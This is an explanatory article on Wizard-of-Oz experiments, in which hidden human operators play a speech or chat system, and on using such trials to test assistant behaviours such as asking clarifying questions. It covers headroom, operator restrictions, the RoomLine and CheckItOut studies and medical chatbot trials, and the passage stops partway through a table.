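# Testing AI Assistant Behaviours with Human Operators Before Training Them

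## What a Wizard-of-Oz study is and what a human ceiling means

A Wizard-of-Oz study is an experiment in which a person performs some or all of a machine's part, usually without the user knowing. That person is the operator, often called the "wizard" in the literature. Designers of speech and language software have run such studies since the 1970s, mostly to learn how people would use a program that nobody could yet build. Developers of AI assistants can use the method more narrowly. Before training an assistant to do something new, such as asking a question before it gives advice, they can have a person do it instead and observe whether users end up better off.

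Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, describe a cheap way to run a session using two personal computers linked by a cable. The user sits at one and sees a welcome message from a home banking system, followed by a menu. The operator sits at the other, perhaps down the hallway, and sees each keystroke as the user types it, so the operator can start on an answer before the user has finished the question. The operator sends common replies with function keys and types anything else by hand. In a sample log, which Green and Wei-Haas made up for illustration, the user chooses "none of the above" from the menu and then types that this is a stickup. No stored reply fits, so the operator types that "stickup" is not a legal operation. This reply takes 25 seconds, compared with one or two seconds for most of the stored menu lines.

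The user in such a session believes that a banking program is answering. The researchers create this false belief because people may behave differently towards a machine than towards a person. The operator knows that the program doesn't exist, and knows the rules it would follow if it did. The researchers also know both things, and can read the timed log afterwards.

### Origins

Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, trace the method to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested the idea of a self-service airline ticket kiosk. According to Green and Wei-Haas, researchers in Alphonse Chapanis's communications laboratory at Johns Hopkins University had conceived something similar by 1975 and called it the "experimenter in the loop" technique. Jeff Kelley, a doctoral student there, gave the method its present name. Someone at a seminar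 apparently asked what would happen if the user saw the experimenter, and Kelley answered that this was what happened to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, confirms that there was a real curtain and dates the name to around 1980.

The best-known early study, *Composing Letters with a Simulated Listening Typewriter* (Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz, 1983), examined whether an imperfect speech recogniser would be useful for writing letters by dictation. No recogniser of the time was good enough for the experiment. In *A Simulated Listening Typewriter*, a later essay on the study, Chris Schmandt recalls building speech interfaces in the early 1980s with equipment that cost $70,000 and had a vocabulary of 120 words.

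Gould's team at IBM put a skilled typist in another room. The participant dictated into a microphone in front of a screen, the typist typed, and a program checked each word against a vocabulary of 1,000 or 5,000 words before displaying it. A word outside the vocabulary appeared as two dots. Another version displayed every word. To imitate a recogniser that needs a pause after each word, the apparatus muted the speaker for a few seconds whenever the typist began to enter a word. Participants could erase the last word by saying "nuts".

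Schmandt describes two experiments. In one, people who had never dictated took part for two days each and also wrote letters by hand. In the other, IBM executives who dictated routinely took part for a day and, for comparison, also used a dictation machine and a secretary taking shorthand. The letters made requests, such as for a job or a grant, and English teachers ranked them by how likely a reader was to say yes. The researchers also measured speed and length and asked people what they preferred.

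Gould and colleagues concluded that some versions could be at least as good as handwriting and dictation, even on first use, and that a large vocabulary with pauses between words might be enough for a useful product. The executives, however, found the simulated recognisers annoyingly slower than the dictation they knew. Among the novices, composition time varied much more between people than between versions of the machine.

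A group at the University of Dundee later repeated part of the study. A typist at an ordinary keyboard cannot keep up with natural speech, so Murray, Arnott and colleagues (1990), in *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor*, gave their operator a shorthand machine. Participants still did not write faster. In the second experiment, 22 students composed 10.9 words a minute by voice, about the same as Gould's novices, and 17.9 by hand. In a later experiment, the simulated system was also significantly slower than a keyboard word processor, and the group concluded that typewriters controlled by speech alone would be acceptable only where people needed their hands free. Gould's team had never compared dictation with typing, which Schmandt presumes was because few people could type. Executives later learned to type, so the alternative to dictation was no longer handwriting.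 A study with a human operator can only show an improvement over the alternatives the researchers test.

Kelley's program, CAL, kept an appointment calendar and took instructions in typed English. Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications*, built it in six steps:

1. He interviewed 23 business professionals about how they kept their calendars.
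2. He wrote the functions that stored and changed appointments.
3. He played the entire language side himself, with no language software in place.
4. He used what people had typed to write a first language processor.
5. Fifteen participants used that program while he watched a copy of their screen from another room and stepped in when it failed. After each session he added what it had missed.
6. Six new participants used the program with no operator at all.

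The first participant added 55 words to the dictionary, which almost stopped growing after ten one-hour sessions. On average, each participant used about two words that nobody else did.

In the last step the six participants stored 87 appointments. Three were stored incorrectly and never corrected, which gives a score of 97 percent. Kelley's stricter count also included two that were stored incorrectly but caught by the user, two that the program gave up on, and five where the program checked with the user in case it had misread them and then got the appointment right. If all twelve count as errors, the score falls to 86 percent. Kelley doubted that the last five were errors, because a competent human secretary would have asked too.

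CAL sometimes made assumptions instead of asking. Given a meeting "from 11 till 2", it assumed 11 in the morning until 2 in the afternoon. Kelley wrote that checking every assumption would add more work than it would save. Twelve of the people he interviewed did not mind the assumptions and five disliked them. But he reports no trial of a version that checked every time, so his claim about extra work was a designer's judgment. It may well have been right, but an operator could have tested it by asking in some sessions and assuming in others.

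### Replacing the whole system or one part of it

In his third step, Kelley stood in for every part of the system that handled language. Gould's typist stood in only for speech recognition. The Dundee operator also stood in for speech recognition, and from the fourth experiment onwards a real program interpreted the spoken editing commands.

An operator can also choose the reply. In *Supporting the Wizard*, Schlögl, Schneider and colleagues studied a system that recommends broadband packages to German-speaking customers. They wrote 32 replies in advance, ten of them with gaps to fill in, and real translation software produced the German. The operator listened to the customer and picked a reply. In *Eliza meets the Wizard-of-Oz*, Dow, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tried two ways of dividing the work between operators and software during a three-month gallery installation with animated characters.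 In one, operators typed what visitors said, and software worked out the meaning and chose the characters' lines. In the other, operators stepped in later in the process and made selections themselves.

Which parts of the assistant the operator should play depends on what the researchers want to learn. Suppose they are testing an assistant that asks clarifying questions before it gives advice. When a user writes that their home internet is slow, for example, it first asks whether every device is affected. If the operator plays the whole assistant, they write both the questions and the advice, so users may do better because a knowledgeable person advised them, not because of the questions. In a more controlled design, an existing model writes the advice in both conditions, and the operator decides only whether to ask a question and what to ask. The difference in outcome then comes from the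 questions. The drawback is that the model's faults can affect the result, since a good question will look useless if the model ignores the user's answer.

### Exploring, collecting and testing

Researchers run these studies for several purposes, and a study that serves one of them well may be worthless for another.

Some researchers run these studies to explore a design. In *Typist Experiment*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) had ten pairs of people play author and typist to see how people dictate to one another. They identified difficulties, such as the ambiguity of spoken instructions, and ways a future system might help. A study like this needs no control condition, and in this one nobody had to pretend to be a machine.

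Other Wizard-of-Oz studies are meant to collect language data. In one, Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984) had a hidden operator handle the commands that an e-mail program could not, and then extended the program to handle more of them alone. Kelley's third and fifth steps had the same aim. The important result of these studies is the record of what users typed, and the operator only has to keep the conversation going.

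A behaviour here is a describable way for an assistant to act in a class of situations. To test whether a behaviour helps, researchers compare two groups of sessions on the same outcome. In the human-run condition, an operator performs the behaviour. In the control condition, the behaviour is absent or occurs at random times. Among the early studies, the typewriter experiments come closest to this design, since people also wrote the same kind of letter by other means.

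Few researchers seem to use the method this way. When Schlögl and colleagues interviewed 20 people with experience of Wizard-of-Oz studies, 13 said they used them to explore new design ideas, eight to collect data, and two mentioned comparing specific designs. A successful study of the other kinds is easy to mistake for a successful test. CAL understood up to 97 percent of what people asked it to store, and many of its users were delighted with it, but we can't tell from either fact whether they would keep a better calendar with CAL than on paper. Kelley says he made no controlled comparison with other modes of input, and three of the people he interviewed thought pencil and paper would always be better.

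### Ceiling, headroom and surviving share

The result of a test also depends on how skilled the operators are. The *human baseline* is the result that ordinary people reach, for example the average of whoever was available to play the machine. The *human ceiling* is the best result that skilled people reach under stated conditions, such as a fixed time per reply. The *theoretical upper bound*, the only one of the three that limits what a machine can do, is the best result that any policy could reach with the same information. A policy is a written or learned rule for choosing an action in each situation.

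An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose 100 people write in about slow home internet. In 40 of the messages the cause is clear, and immediate advice solves the problem. Each of the other 60 fits two causes equally well, and these need different remedies, so advice given without asking a question is right half the time. Fifty of these 60 people could identify the cause if asked the right question, and the other ten would not know the answer to any question. Ordinary operators find the right question for 20 people and skilled operators for 40. The rest of the 60 get a guess.

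| | Solved at once | Solved after a question | Solved by a guess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control condition, no questions | 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Human baseline, ordinary operators | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Human ceiling, skilled operators | 40 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Theoretical upper bound | 40 | 50 | 5 | 95 |

The bottom row is available only because the example specifies how many people could have answered, which nobody knows in a real trial. But researchers can at least estimate the ceiling by finding good operators and observing what they achieve.

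Two quantities follow from such a table:

headroom = outcome in the human-run condition − outcome in the control condition

surviving share = (outcome of the automated system − outcome in the control condition) ÷ headroom

With skilled operators, the headroom is 90 − 70, or 20 users in every hundred. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to ask questions, and it then solves 85 problems. Its gain over control is 15, so the surviving share is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. An assistant that solved 93 would have a surviving share of 1.15, which is possible because 93 is above the human ceiling but below the upper bound. An assistant that asked needless questions until people gave up, and solved only 66, would have a surviving share of −0.2.

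The headroom and the surviving share both depend on the operators. If ordinary operators had run the trial, the headroom would have been 10, and the same assistant, which solved 85 problems, would have had a surviving share of 1.5 instead of 0.75. Operators can differ a good deal, so a surviving share means little unless the researchers also say who the operators were. The share also becomes unreliable when the headroom is small. With a headroom of two users in a hundred, one user more or less changes the share by 0.5, and with a headroom of zero the share is undefined.

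## How a human-run trial shows that a better behaviour exists

When an automated telephone system can't understand a caller, it can ask the caller to repeat, offer help, or move on to a different question. Many designers fix the order of responses in advance, such as an apology, then help, then a transfer to a person. A system that chose its response according to the situation might do better, but it would need a lot of data to learn how. Before trying to train one, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, had a person choose the responses to see whether good choices made any difference.

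### The room-booking experiment

RoomLine was a telephone system for booking 13 conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. On about one turn in six, it got no usable meaning from what the caller said, which Bohus and Rudnicky call a non-understanding. RoomLine could always detect a non-understanding, but not its cause.

The system had ten ways to respond when it could not interpret a caller's answer. Bohus and Rudnicky call these strategies. For example, if it had asked whether the caller wanted a small or a large room, it could ask the caller to repeat or rephrase the answer, repeat its own question, or list things the caller could say. It could also stay silent, as if it had heard nothing, or drop the question and start suggesting particular rooms.

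The 46 participants were mostly undergraduates and university staff. Bohus and Rudnicky divided them at random into two groups, balanced by gender and by whether people were native speakers of North American English. Each participant had 40 minutes to complete up to ten booking tasks and earned more for each one they completed. The tasks were presented as pictures, so participants had to use their own words.

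In the control condition, RoomLine picked one of the ten strategies at random after every non-understanding. In the human-run condition, Bohus acted as the operator and chose the strategy while listening to the call and reading the speech recogniser's output on a screen. Bohus had one or two seconds to decide, because a longer pause might have revealed that a person was involved. The two versions were otherwise identical, so any difference between the groups, beyond chance, had to come from how the strategy was chosen.

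| | Control condition | Human-run condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, non-native speakers | 31.6% | 57.4% |
| Tasks completed, native speakers | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Satisfaction from 1 to 7, all participants | 4.00 | 3.87 |
| Word error rate in the turn after a failure, all participants | 44.5% | 35.4% |
| Requests to repeat that led to a turn RoomLine understood | 33.7% | 53.0% |

The headroom was 25.8 percentage points for non-native speakers, about half the gap between them and native speakers in the control condition, and zero for native speakers. The exact size of the headroom for non-native speakers is uncertain because the trial had only 12 of them and one operator.

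Native speakers probably had too few failures for the operator to change many outcomes. RoomLine failed to understand 13.4 percent of their turns, compared with 25.2 percent for non-native speakers. From the control sessions, Bohus and Rudnicky estimated that failures on up to 10 percent of turns have little effect on the chance of completing a task, but that as the rate rises from 10 to 30 percent, the expected chance of success falls from 90 to 52 percent. The operator did have some effect on native speakers' calls, where the recogniser's word error rate after a failure fell from 35.7 to 26.6 percent, but most of these callers would have got their room anyway.

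The change in satisfaction was too small to distinguish from chance. Non-native speakers gave an average rating of 2.67 in both conditions, although those in the human-run condition completed far more tasks. Each participant gave only one rating and the ratings varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The "please repeat" strategy best shows how the operator helped. It was among the worst of the ten strategies when RoomLine used it at random. Asking the caller to repeat works if a door slammed while they were speaking, but not if they said "erase reservation" to a system that recognises only "cancel" and "delete", because they will say the same thing again. Someone listening to the call can tell these cases apart. Bohus used this strategy more than any other, and with better timing it did about as well as the best strategies. Results for the other nine didn't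 change significantly, though Bohus used some so rarely that a change would have been hard to detect.

### Why the operator could hear the caller

RoomLine could not have copied these choices directly, because the operator knew what the caller had said and RoomLine did not have that information. This is privileged information, meaning anything the operator can perceive or know that the planned system could not. Other researchers take care to withhold it, but Bohus and Rudnicky allowed it because they only wanted to find out whether a better policy existed. They left for later whether a system could learn one.

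The reasoning is easier to follow with two sets of policies. Let S contain every policy that uses only what the system can detect, and let H contain every policy that may also use what the operator hears. A policy in H is free to ignore the extra information, so everything in S is also in H. It follows that:

best outcome in S ≤ best outcome in H

If the operator does better than the control condition, at least one policy that a human can follow beats control. The best policy that an AI system can follow may be worse than the best human one, and might be no better than control. The trial therefore shows that a better policy exists, but not that any system could follow it.

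Suppose the operator does no better than control, and the operator's choices were close to the best in H. Then the best outcome in H is close to control, and the best outcome in S can't be higher than the best in H, so training a system to choose would be largely a waste of time.

If Bohus had been unable to listen, a null result could have meant either that there was no better policy or that nobody could have found it within two seconds from a garbled transcript. Bohus and Rudnicky give this as their reason for letting the operator listen. A failure under such favourable conditions would have cast much more doubt on the whole idea.

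The inequality assumes that the operator has all the information the system has, and more. In practice, a machine may use signals that a person can't take in. RoomLine could measure noise levels and count the words its recogniser was unsure of, but an operator with two seconds to decide could hardly weigh all that. So a null result from a human operator is strong evidence against a behaviour, but a machine might still find a policy that people cannot.

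The same approach would work for the assistant that asks about slow home internet. Researchers could show the operator a technician's notes on which messages are ambiguous, so that questions go only to people who need them. If those people still did no better, an assistant that has to guess who needs a question would be unlikely to help.

### What follows from a gain or a null result

After a human-run trial shows a gain, it makes sense to look for a policy that the system can follow with the information it has. Bohus and Rudnicky began doing so in the same paper. Bohus (2007) reports in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* that a deployed system learned a more effective recovery policy, which the 2005 comparison alone could not have established.

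How much a gain means also depends on the control condition, and random choice is easy to beat. When RoomLine chose at random, its longest help message led to a turn it understood 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.1 percent for the operator's choices overall. A system that always gave the long message might therefore have matched the operator on this measure. The comparison is rough because the 58.5 percent comes from only 65 uses, and callers might well lose patience with a long message after every failure. But Bohus and Rudnicky did not test a fixed rule, so their experiment shows that the operator's policy was better than chance, but not whether it was better than a simple rule. For clarifying questions, a developer could add a condition in which the assistant always asks. If that does as well as a skilled operator, there is no need to train the assistant to judge when to ask.

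A null result counts against a behaviour only if the operator was good enough to produce a gain and the trial was large enough to detect it. Bohus had helped design the experiment and knew RoomLine very well. Someone hired for the day might have chosen little better than chance, and the result would then have reflected their inexperience. But even Bohus may have struggled to pick one of ten strategies in a second or two, and Bohus and Rudnicky suggest this as a reason why nine of them showed no improvement. An operator behind a text assistant can probably take longer, because its users are used to waiting for a reply. The null result for satisfaction is almost no evidence either way, because there were so few ratings.

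Even a perfect operator can fail if all the available actions are poor. Before giving their results, Bohus and Rudnicky note that if the ten strategies did not suit callers' problems, choosing well among them would achieve little, and the effort would be better spent on inventing new ones. In RoomLine, about 30 percent of non-understandings came from phrases outside its grammar or requests for things it could not do. A caller might ask for a room on "Monday or Tuesday", but RoomLine could not handle "or", and none of the strategies told callers that. The help messages explained how to answer the current question, which did not help callers who wanted something else.

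After a null result, researchers should check the actions available to the operator before they give up on the behaviour. For example, they can run more sessions in which the operator can type anything. If users then do better, the behaviour may be worth having, but the assistant needs different things to say. In the internet example, an operator limited to five prepared questions can't help anyone if none of them helps tell one cause from another.

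### A medical trial with no human-run condition

A trial without a human-run condition can show that an assistant fails to help people, yet leave its developers unsure what to change. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, which a University of Oxford team ran with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read about a patient, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and imagined being that patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

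Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and named a relevant condition more often.

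Most of the loss happened after the models gave their answers. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, roughly 26 points below what the models achieved alone. The participants' own answers were at least another 30 points lower. The scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, so participants who listed every condition the model mentioned would have done about twice as well.

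Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in just seven of those 16 did the participant mention further symptoms later. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and argue that medical assistants will need similar skills. They may be right, but no doctor interviewed anyone in this trial, and several other explanations fit the results:

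- Participants were acting out an illness for £2.25, and might have given a doctor the same incomplete account.
- The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only about a third were correct, and participants may have had no way to tell which ones to believe.
- Participants may have discounted good advice because it came from a machine.
- According to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, the models ran without system instructions, the standing directions that developers use to shape how a model behaves.

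Bean and colleagues wanted to know whether these models were ready for the public, which they could answer without separating the explanations, but a developer deciding what to train next needs to separate them.

Later work has tested one of them. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to five versions of a Google model. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before reaching a diagnosis. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, each of those four versions had included that diagnosis in its list of five possibilities significantly more often than the user-led version had. So asking questions helps a model reach the right diagnosis. But Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's list, while the larger loss in Oxford occurred between the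 model's suggestions and what people concluded from them. Clinicians only read transcripts and wrote their own lists, which were less accurate than the model's, so we don't know whether they would have asked better questions.

A developer can easily make a model ask before it advises, but the model may still ask the wrong questions. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave four written cases to three models for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In nine of the 12 combinations, the model's first reply offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the first replies did so when the models were given a short instruction to ask first. In one case, a vomiting patient suspected food poisoning and had not mentioned having diabetes and skipping an insulin dose. None of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication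 without the instruction, and only one did with it.

Grading the models' conversations afterwards also does not show what a clinician would have achieved. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters scored twelve of the Oxford conversations with an instrument designed for assessing doctors. When one model failed to reply, one rater interpreted the silence as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

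A clinician typing in the same chat window could separate most of these explanations, provided that participants in every condition believed they were talking to a model. The clinician could take over the whole conversation or only half of it:

| Who asks the questions | Who gives the advice | What an improvement over the model alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Clinician | These participants can do better through a chat window |
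| Clinician | Model | The model asked too few questions, or the wrong ones |
| Model | Clinician | The model's advice was wrong, unclear or unconvincing |

If participants did well with a clinician they believed was a machine, distrust of machines could not be the main problem. If they did no better with the clinician than with the models, the likely causes would be the participants, the written cases or the chat window. Training a model to interview patients would then probably not raise its score in this trial.

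Drug trials raise a similar problem. According to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a finding that a new drug is no worse than an existing one is evidence that it works only if the trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from an ineffective one. The Oxford trial could clearly detect differences in how well people named conditions, since the control group did better than all three model groups. It is less clear that the trial could detect differences in how well they chose what to do. Overall, participants chose correctly 43 percent of the time, with no significant difference between any model's group and the control group. Nobody knows whether even a good doctor could have raised that figure through the same chat window.

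## Limiting what the operator can see and do

Bohus could hear RoomLine's callers, so the gain in that trial showed only that a better policy exists for someone who can hear them. To find out whether a system could do better with the information it gets, researchers have to show the operator only what the planned system would receive, allow only the actions it could take, and check again for a gain over the control condition.

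An operator who works from the system's inputs and picks among its actions is following some policy in S, the set of policies that use only what the system can detect, even if they could not write it down. If this operator beats the control condition by more than chance would explain, then

outcome in the control condition < outcome with the restricted operator ≤ best outcome in S

and the system's inputs must contain enough information for a better behaviour. A developer may still fail to train a system that uses them as well, since the operator also draws on a lifetime of reading and talking to people. This general knowledge doesn't spoil the argument, because it is the same for every user and so belongs to the policy. News about today's users does spoil it. An operator who heard on the radio that a cable is down in one town has privileged information, even if their screen shows exactly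 what the assistant would see.

The price of these restrictions is the weaker null result that Bohus and Rudnicky wanted to avoid.

### Reading instead of hearing

*Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (Skantze, 2003), a study at KTH in Stockholm, used operators who could not hear the user. Eight users and eight operators, all native Swedish speakers, worked in pairs, and each pair did five tasks. The user had to get from one department to another on a simulated campus but saw only the part of the map around them. The operator had the whole map but had to work out the user's position from the user's descriptions. A speech recogniser with a vocabulary of about 350 words turned the user's speech into text on the operator's screen, with doubtful words in lighter grey. The word error rate was about 42 percent. When one user asked whether to go past the wooden house, the operator read "street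 that there house".

The pairs still completed 80 percent of the tasks within the ten minutes allowed. Operators often failed to understand what users said, but they were good at judging which words to ignore, so they seldom misunderstood. According to *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, a later chapter of Skantze's thesis, operators fully understood more than half of the 736 things users said.

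When operators could not understand an utterance at all, they said so, gave the next direction anyway, or asked about the user's position, for example whether the user could see a restaurant sign. They did each about equally often. After asking about position, they failed to understand the next utterance significantly less often than usual. The other two responses did not lead to this improvement. The thesis chapter suggests that a specific question narrows down what the user might say, which makes even a garbled answer easier to interpret.

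After each task, users rated how well they had done. Their ratings were lower when the task took longer and when the operator had admitted not understanding more often. The number of failures had no detectable effect in itself, and in interviews users generally said the operator had almost always understood them.

However, operators chose their own responses, so they may have asked about position mainly when they already had a good idea where the user was. RoomLine provides better evidence because its control condition used randomly chosen strategies. The thesis chapter notes that moving on to a different question led to recovery more often there than any other strategy. But this may not hold when recognition is very poor. *Learning about Voice Search for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Passonneau, Epstein and colleagues, 2010) describes a study by Williams and Young in which questions about the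 task worked better than explicit repairs at a medium error rate but worse at a high one.

Skantze's operators guided most people across a campus using only a poor transcript and a map. They could say whatever they liked through a device that disguised their voices, so their success does not show that a system could do the same with a fixed set of replies. Skantze had considered having them type, but in pilot sessions typing was too slow and operators left out part of what they meant. Prepared replies would have ruled out any strategy he had not anticipated. He was looking for ideas to test later, so he also told users that a person was answering and had no control condition.

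### Fixed actions, a shared database and a clock

Researchers at Columbia University and the City University of New York restricted their operators further while building CheckItOut, a program to take telephone orders for the Andrew Heiskell Braille and Talking Book Library in New York.

Passonneau and colleagues began with a single step, a request for a book by its title. Seven students took turns as user and operator and made 4,172 requests. The operator couldn't hear the user and worked from a speech recogniser's text, which had a word error rate of 71 percent. The operator used this text to search the library's 71,166 titles and saw the closest matches. For example, "roll dwell" brought up *Cromwell*, *Robert Lowell* and *Road to Wealth*, when the user wanted *Road to Wealth*. The operator could offer a title firmly or tentatively, ask a question, or give up.

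Always offering the first match would have been right about 65 percent of the time. The best operator was right 85.5 percent of the time and the next best 81.3 percent, while the other five scored between 69.5 and 73.5 percent. Most of the difference came from the 28 percent of requests for which the right title was not on the list. The best operator correctly offered nothing in 64 percent of these cases, the next best in 43 percent, and the others in 3 to 20 percent. The best operator therefore did about 20 points better than the first-match rule without access to the caller's voice. However, the measure is generous because it counts correctly offering nothing as a success, even though the caller still has no book.

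In *Wizards' Dialogue Strategies to Handle Noisy Speech Recognition* (2010), Ligorio, Epstein and Passonneau then studied whole calls. They trained nine operators and kept the six most skilled and motivated. Ten callers made 913 calls, each with a list of four books to order. Recognition was somewhat better, with a word error rate of about 50 percent. *Toward Habitable Assistance from Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Epstein, Passonneau and colleagues, 2012) reports that operators had 43 permitted actions, including searches by title, author or catalogue number. They clicked on a question or statement, and a synthetic voice spoke it to the caller.

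Two operators did best, in very different ways:

| | Operator A | Operator B | All six operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct books per call | 2.69 | 2.54 | 2.26 |
| Calls with no correct book | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| Questions per book request | 4.09 | 2.28 | 3.41 |
| Database searches per book request | 2.10 | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| Explicit confirmations per call | 6.76 | 4.18 | 6.07 |

Operator A kept trying to understand the caller, and switched to another kind of search when one failed. Operator B said little and moved on to the next book at the first sign of difficulty, which confused some callers. The two weakest operators averaged 1.9 and 2.05 correct books. They tended to puzzle over the recogniser's words and ask callers to confirm individual ones, and they asked more questions before searching the database.

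The database was therefore important to good performance, because a garbled title is much easier to recognise next to a list of real ones. If the researchers had withheld the search tool, they would have underestimated what CheckItOut could achieve, since it could search the same database. They would have overestimated its performance if the librarian had remembered what each patron usually borrowed, unless CheckItOut also had access to those records.

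The time limit is harder to interpret. A clock on the operator's screen changed colour after six minutes, and the operator then had to finish handling the current book and end the call. This happened in 63 percent of calls. On average, callers ordered 2.45 of their four books, and 2.26 of those were correct. Epstein and colleagues report that operators identified 92 percent of requests correctly, but that figure matches the ratio of 2.26 to 2.45, so it seems to exclude books that callers didn't get to order.

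The researchers set the six-minute limit to keep callers in a good mood, and also warned them that the system would be slow. But a program following the same policy could have got through more books in that time, because it wouldn't need the several seconds a person takes to read a list and click. The result of 2.69 books per call therefore probably underestimates what the policy can achieve. Researchers could make the limit fairer by fixing the number of turns instead of minutes.

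### Removing one advantage at a time

If a fully restricted operator does much worse than an unrestricted one, researchers can test which restriction is responsible by removing the operator's advantages one at a time. *A WOz Variant with Contrastive Conditions* (Levin and Passonneau, 2006) proposes this method and calls it wizard ablation. First, the operator stops hearing the user and instead gets the output of the system's speech recogniser and language-understanding software, but can still respond freely. Next, the operator must also choose from the system's own actions. Finally, the system runs without an operator.

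If performance falls most when the operator loses free choice of action, the system's actions are too limited even for a person, and the developers should add more. If it falls most when the system takes over, the actions are good enough, but the system chooses badly among them or lacks some of the context that people use. Levin and Passonneau describe a design but give no results. In the library calls, operators worked under both restrictions from the start, so the figures do not show how much each one lowered performance.

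In a hypothetical test of the assistant that asks about slow home internet, 100 people write in under each condition. In the first condition, the operator can see live measurements from the user's line, write any question and take as long as necessary.

| Condition (invented numbers) | Problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted operator | 94 | |
| Step 1: no line measurements, only the user's messages | 90 | −4 |
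| Step 2: also limited to twelve prepared questions | 78 | −12 |
| Step 3: also limited to ten seconds per reply | 76 | −2 |
| Control condition, no questions | 70 | |

The headroom shrinks from 24 to 6, and the prepared questions account for two thirds of the loss. The developer would gain more from letting the assistant write its own questions than from connecting it to the line measurements.

This conclusion depends partly on the order of the steps. Suppose that an operator who has the measurements but only twelve prepared questions solves 89 problems, because the measurements often make a question unnecessary. If the researchers restrict the questions first, the score falls by 5, and it falls by another 11 when they remove the measurements. The final score is 78 in either order, but most of the loss now seems to come from removing the measurements. The researchers must run both intermediate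 conditions to discover this. The developer would then know that either improvement alone recovers most of the loss.

Small steps also require large trials. With 100 people per condition, the standard error of the 12-point fall is about 5 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. Skantze's pairs had fewer failures of understanding as they went through their five sessions, so operators who always work through the conditions in the same order may improve with practice just as the restrictions tighten. They may also learn from the line measurements which complaints go with which faults, and remember this after the measurements are removed. Using different operators for each condition avoids both problems, but the trial then needs more operators to average out differences in skill.

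### Restrictions that go out of date

Researchers who don't restrict the operator may promise more than a system can deliver. But if they copy the limits of today's system, they may wrongly conclude that a behaviour is not worth having. In the example, a developer whose current assistant has only twelve prepared questions would measure a headroom of 8 with no time limit, and might drop the idea. If the next version can write its own questions, the relevant headroom is 20.

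Reading the speech experiments this way would be misleading. Passonneau and colleagues deliberately left their recogniser unadapted to spontaneous speech so that operators would have plenty of errors to deal with. Skantze defends using a poor recogniser in a thesis chapter for a similar reason, since a good one would have produced too few failures to analyse. These were sensible choices for studying how people handle errors, but the operators' scores probably understate what people or systems could achieve with a better recogniser.

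Levin and Passonneau's design includes a partial remedy. After the first round, the developers improve the part of the system that chooses what to do next, then repeat the same comparisons with the new actions. Before a first trial, researchers can ask why each restriction exists. An assistant cannot see the lights on a user's router unless the user describes or photographs them, even if the model improves. A short list of replies or a weak search tool may be gone within months. It makes sense to impose lasting limits in every condition, and to test with and without limits that may soon disappear.

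### The same controls for a language-model assistant

A language model answers from the text in its context window, which is the amount it can take in at once. The operator should see the same text, including any files and the developer's standing instructions, and nothing else. The operator in Green and Wei-Haas's banking session saw each keystroke. In a chat trial, this would usually give the operator information the model wouldn't have, because a sentence that the user deletes before sending never reaches the model. A model may also be able to take in hundreds of pages between two messages, which no operator can do, so researchers could let operators read long documents before the session starts.

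If a user comes back two days later and gets the same operator, the operator may remember the first conversation when the assistant would not. To prevent this, researchers can assign a new operator to each session and pass on only the notes that the assistant would have saved.

The operator should have the same search engine and account lookups as the assistant, with the same permissions and results, and should not open a private browser or ask a colleague. Limiting the operator to prepared replies would be artificial, because a language model can write any sentence. But the operator must not promise an engineer's visit if the assistant has no way to book one.

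Reply speed is probably the hardest to match. A model may begin to answer within seconds, while a person may need a minute to read, decide and type. If only the human-run condition is slow, users may lose patience, and a useful behaviour will look worse than it is. Researchers can delay replies in the control condition by the same amount, but then both conditions are slower than the product would be. They can also have the operator decide whether to ask a question and note its point in a few words, then have a model write the message. This saves time and avoids the clipped replies that Skantze saw when operators typed, but researchers need to check that the model's wording keeps the operator's meaning.

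## What users believe they are talking to

Even if an operator has the same text, tools and time as the planned assistant, users may treat the two differently. If they think a person is replying, they may say more, trust the advice more, or be more patient with mistakes. Users of the finished assistant will know it is a machine, so results from people who thought a person was replying may not hold for them.

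The size of the error depends partly on whether both conditions share the belief. Suppose people describe a slow internet connection more fully when they think a person will read the description:

| Problems solved per 100 (invented numbers) | Users believe a machine is replying | Users believe a person is replying |
|---|---|---|
| Control condition, no questions | 70 | 78 |
| Human-run condition, with questions | 90 | 92 |

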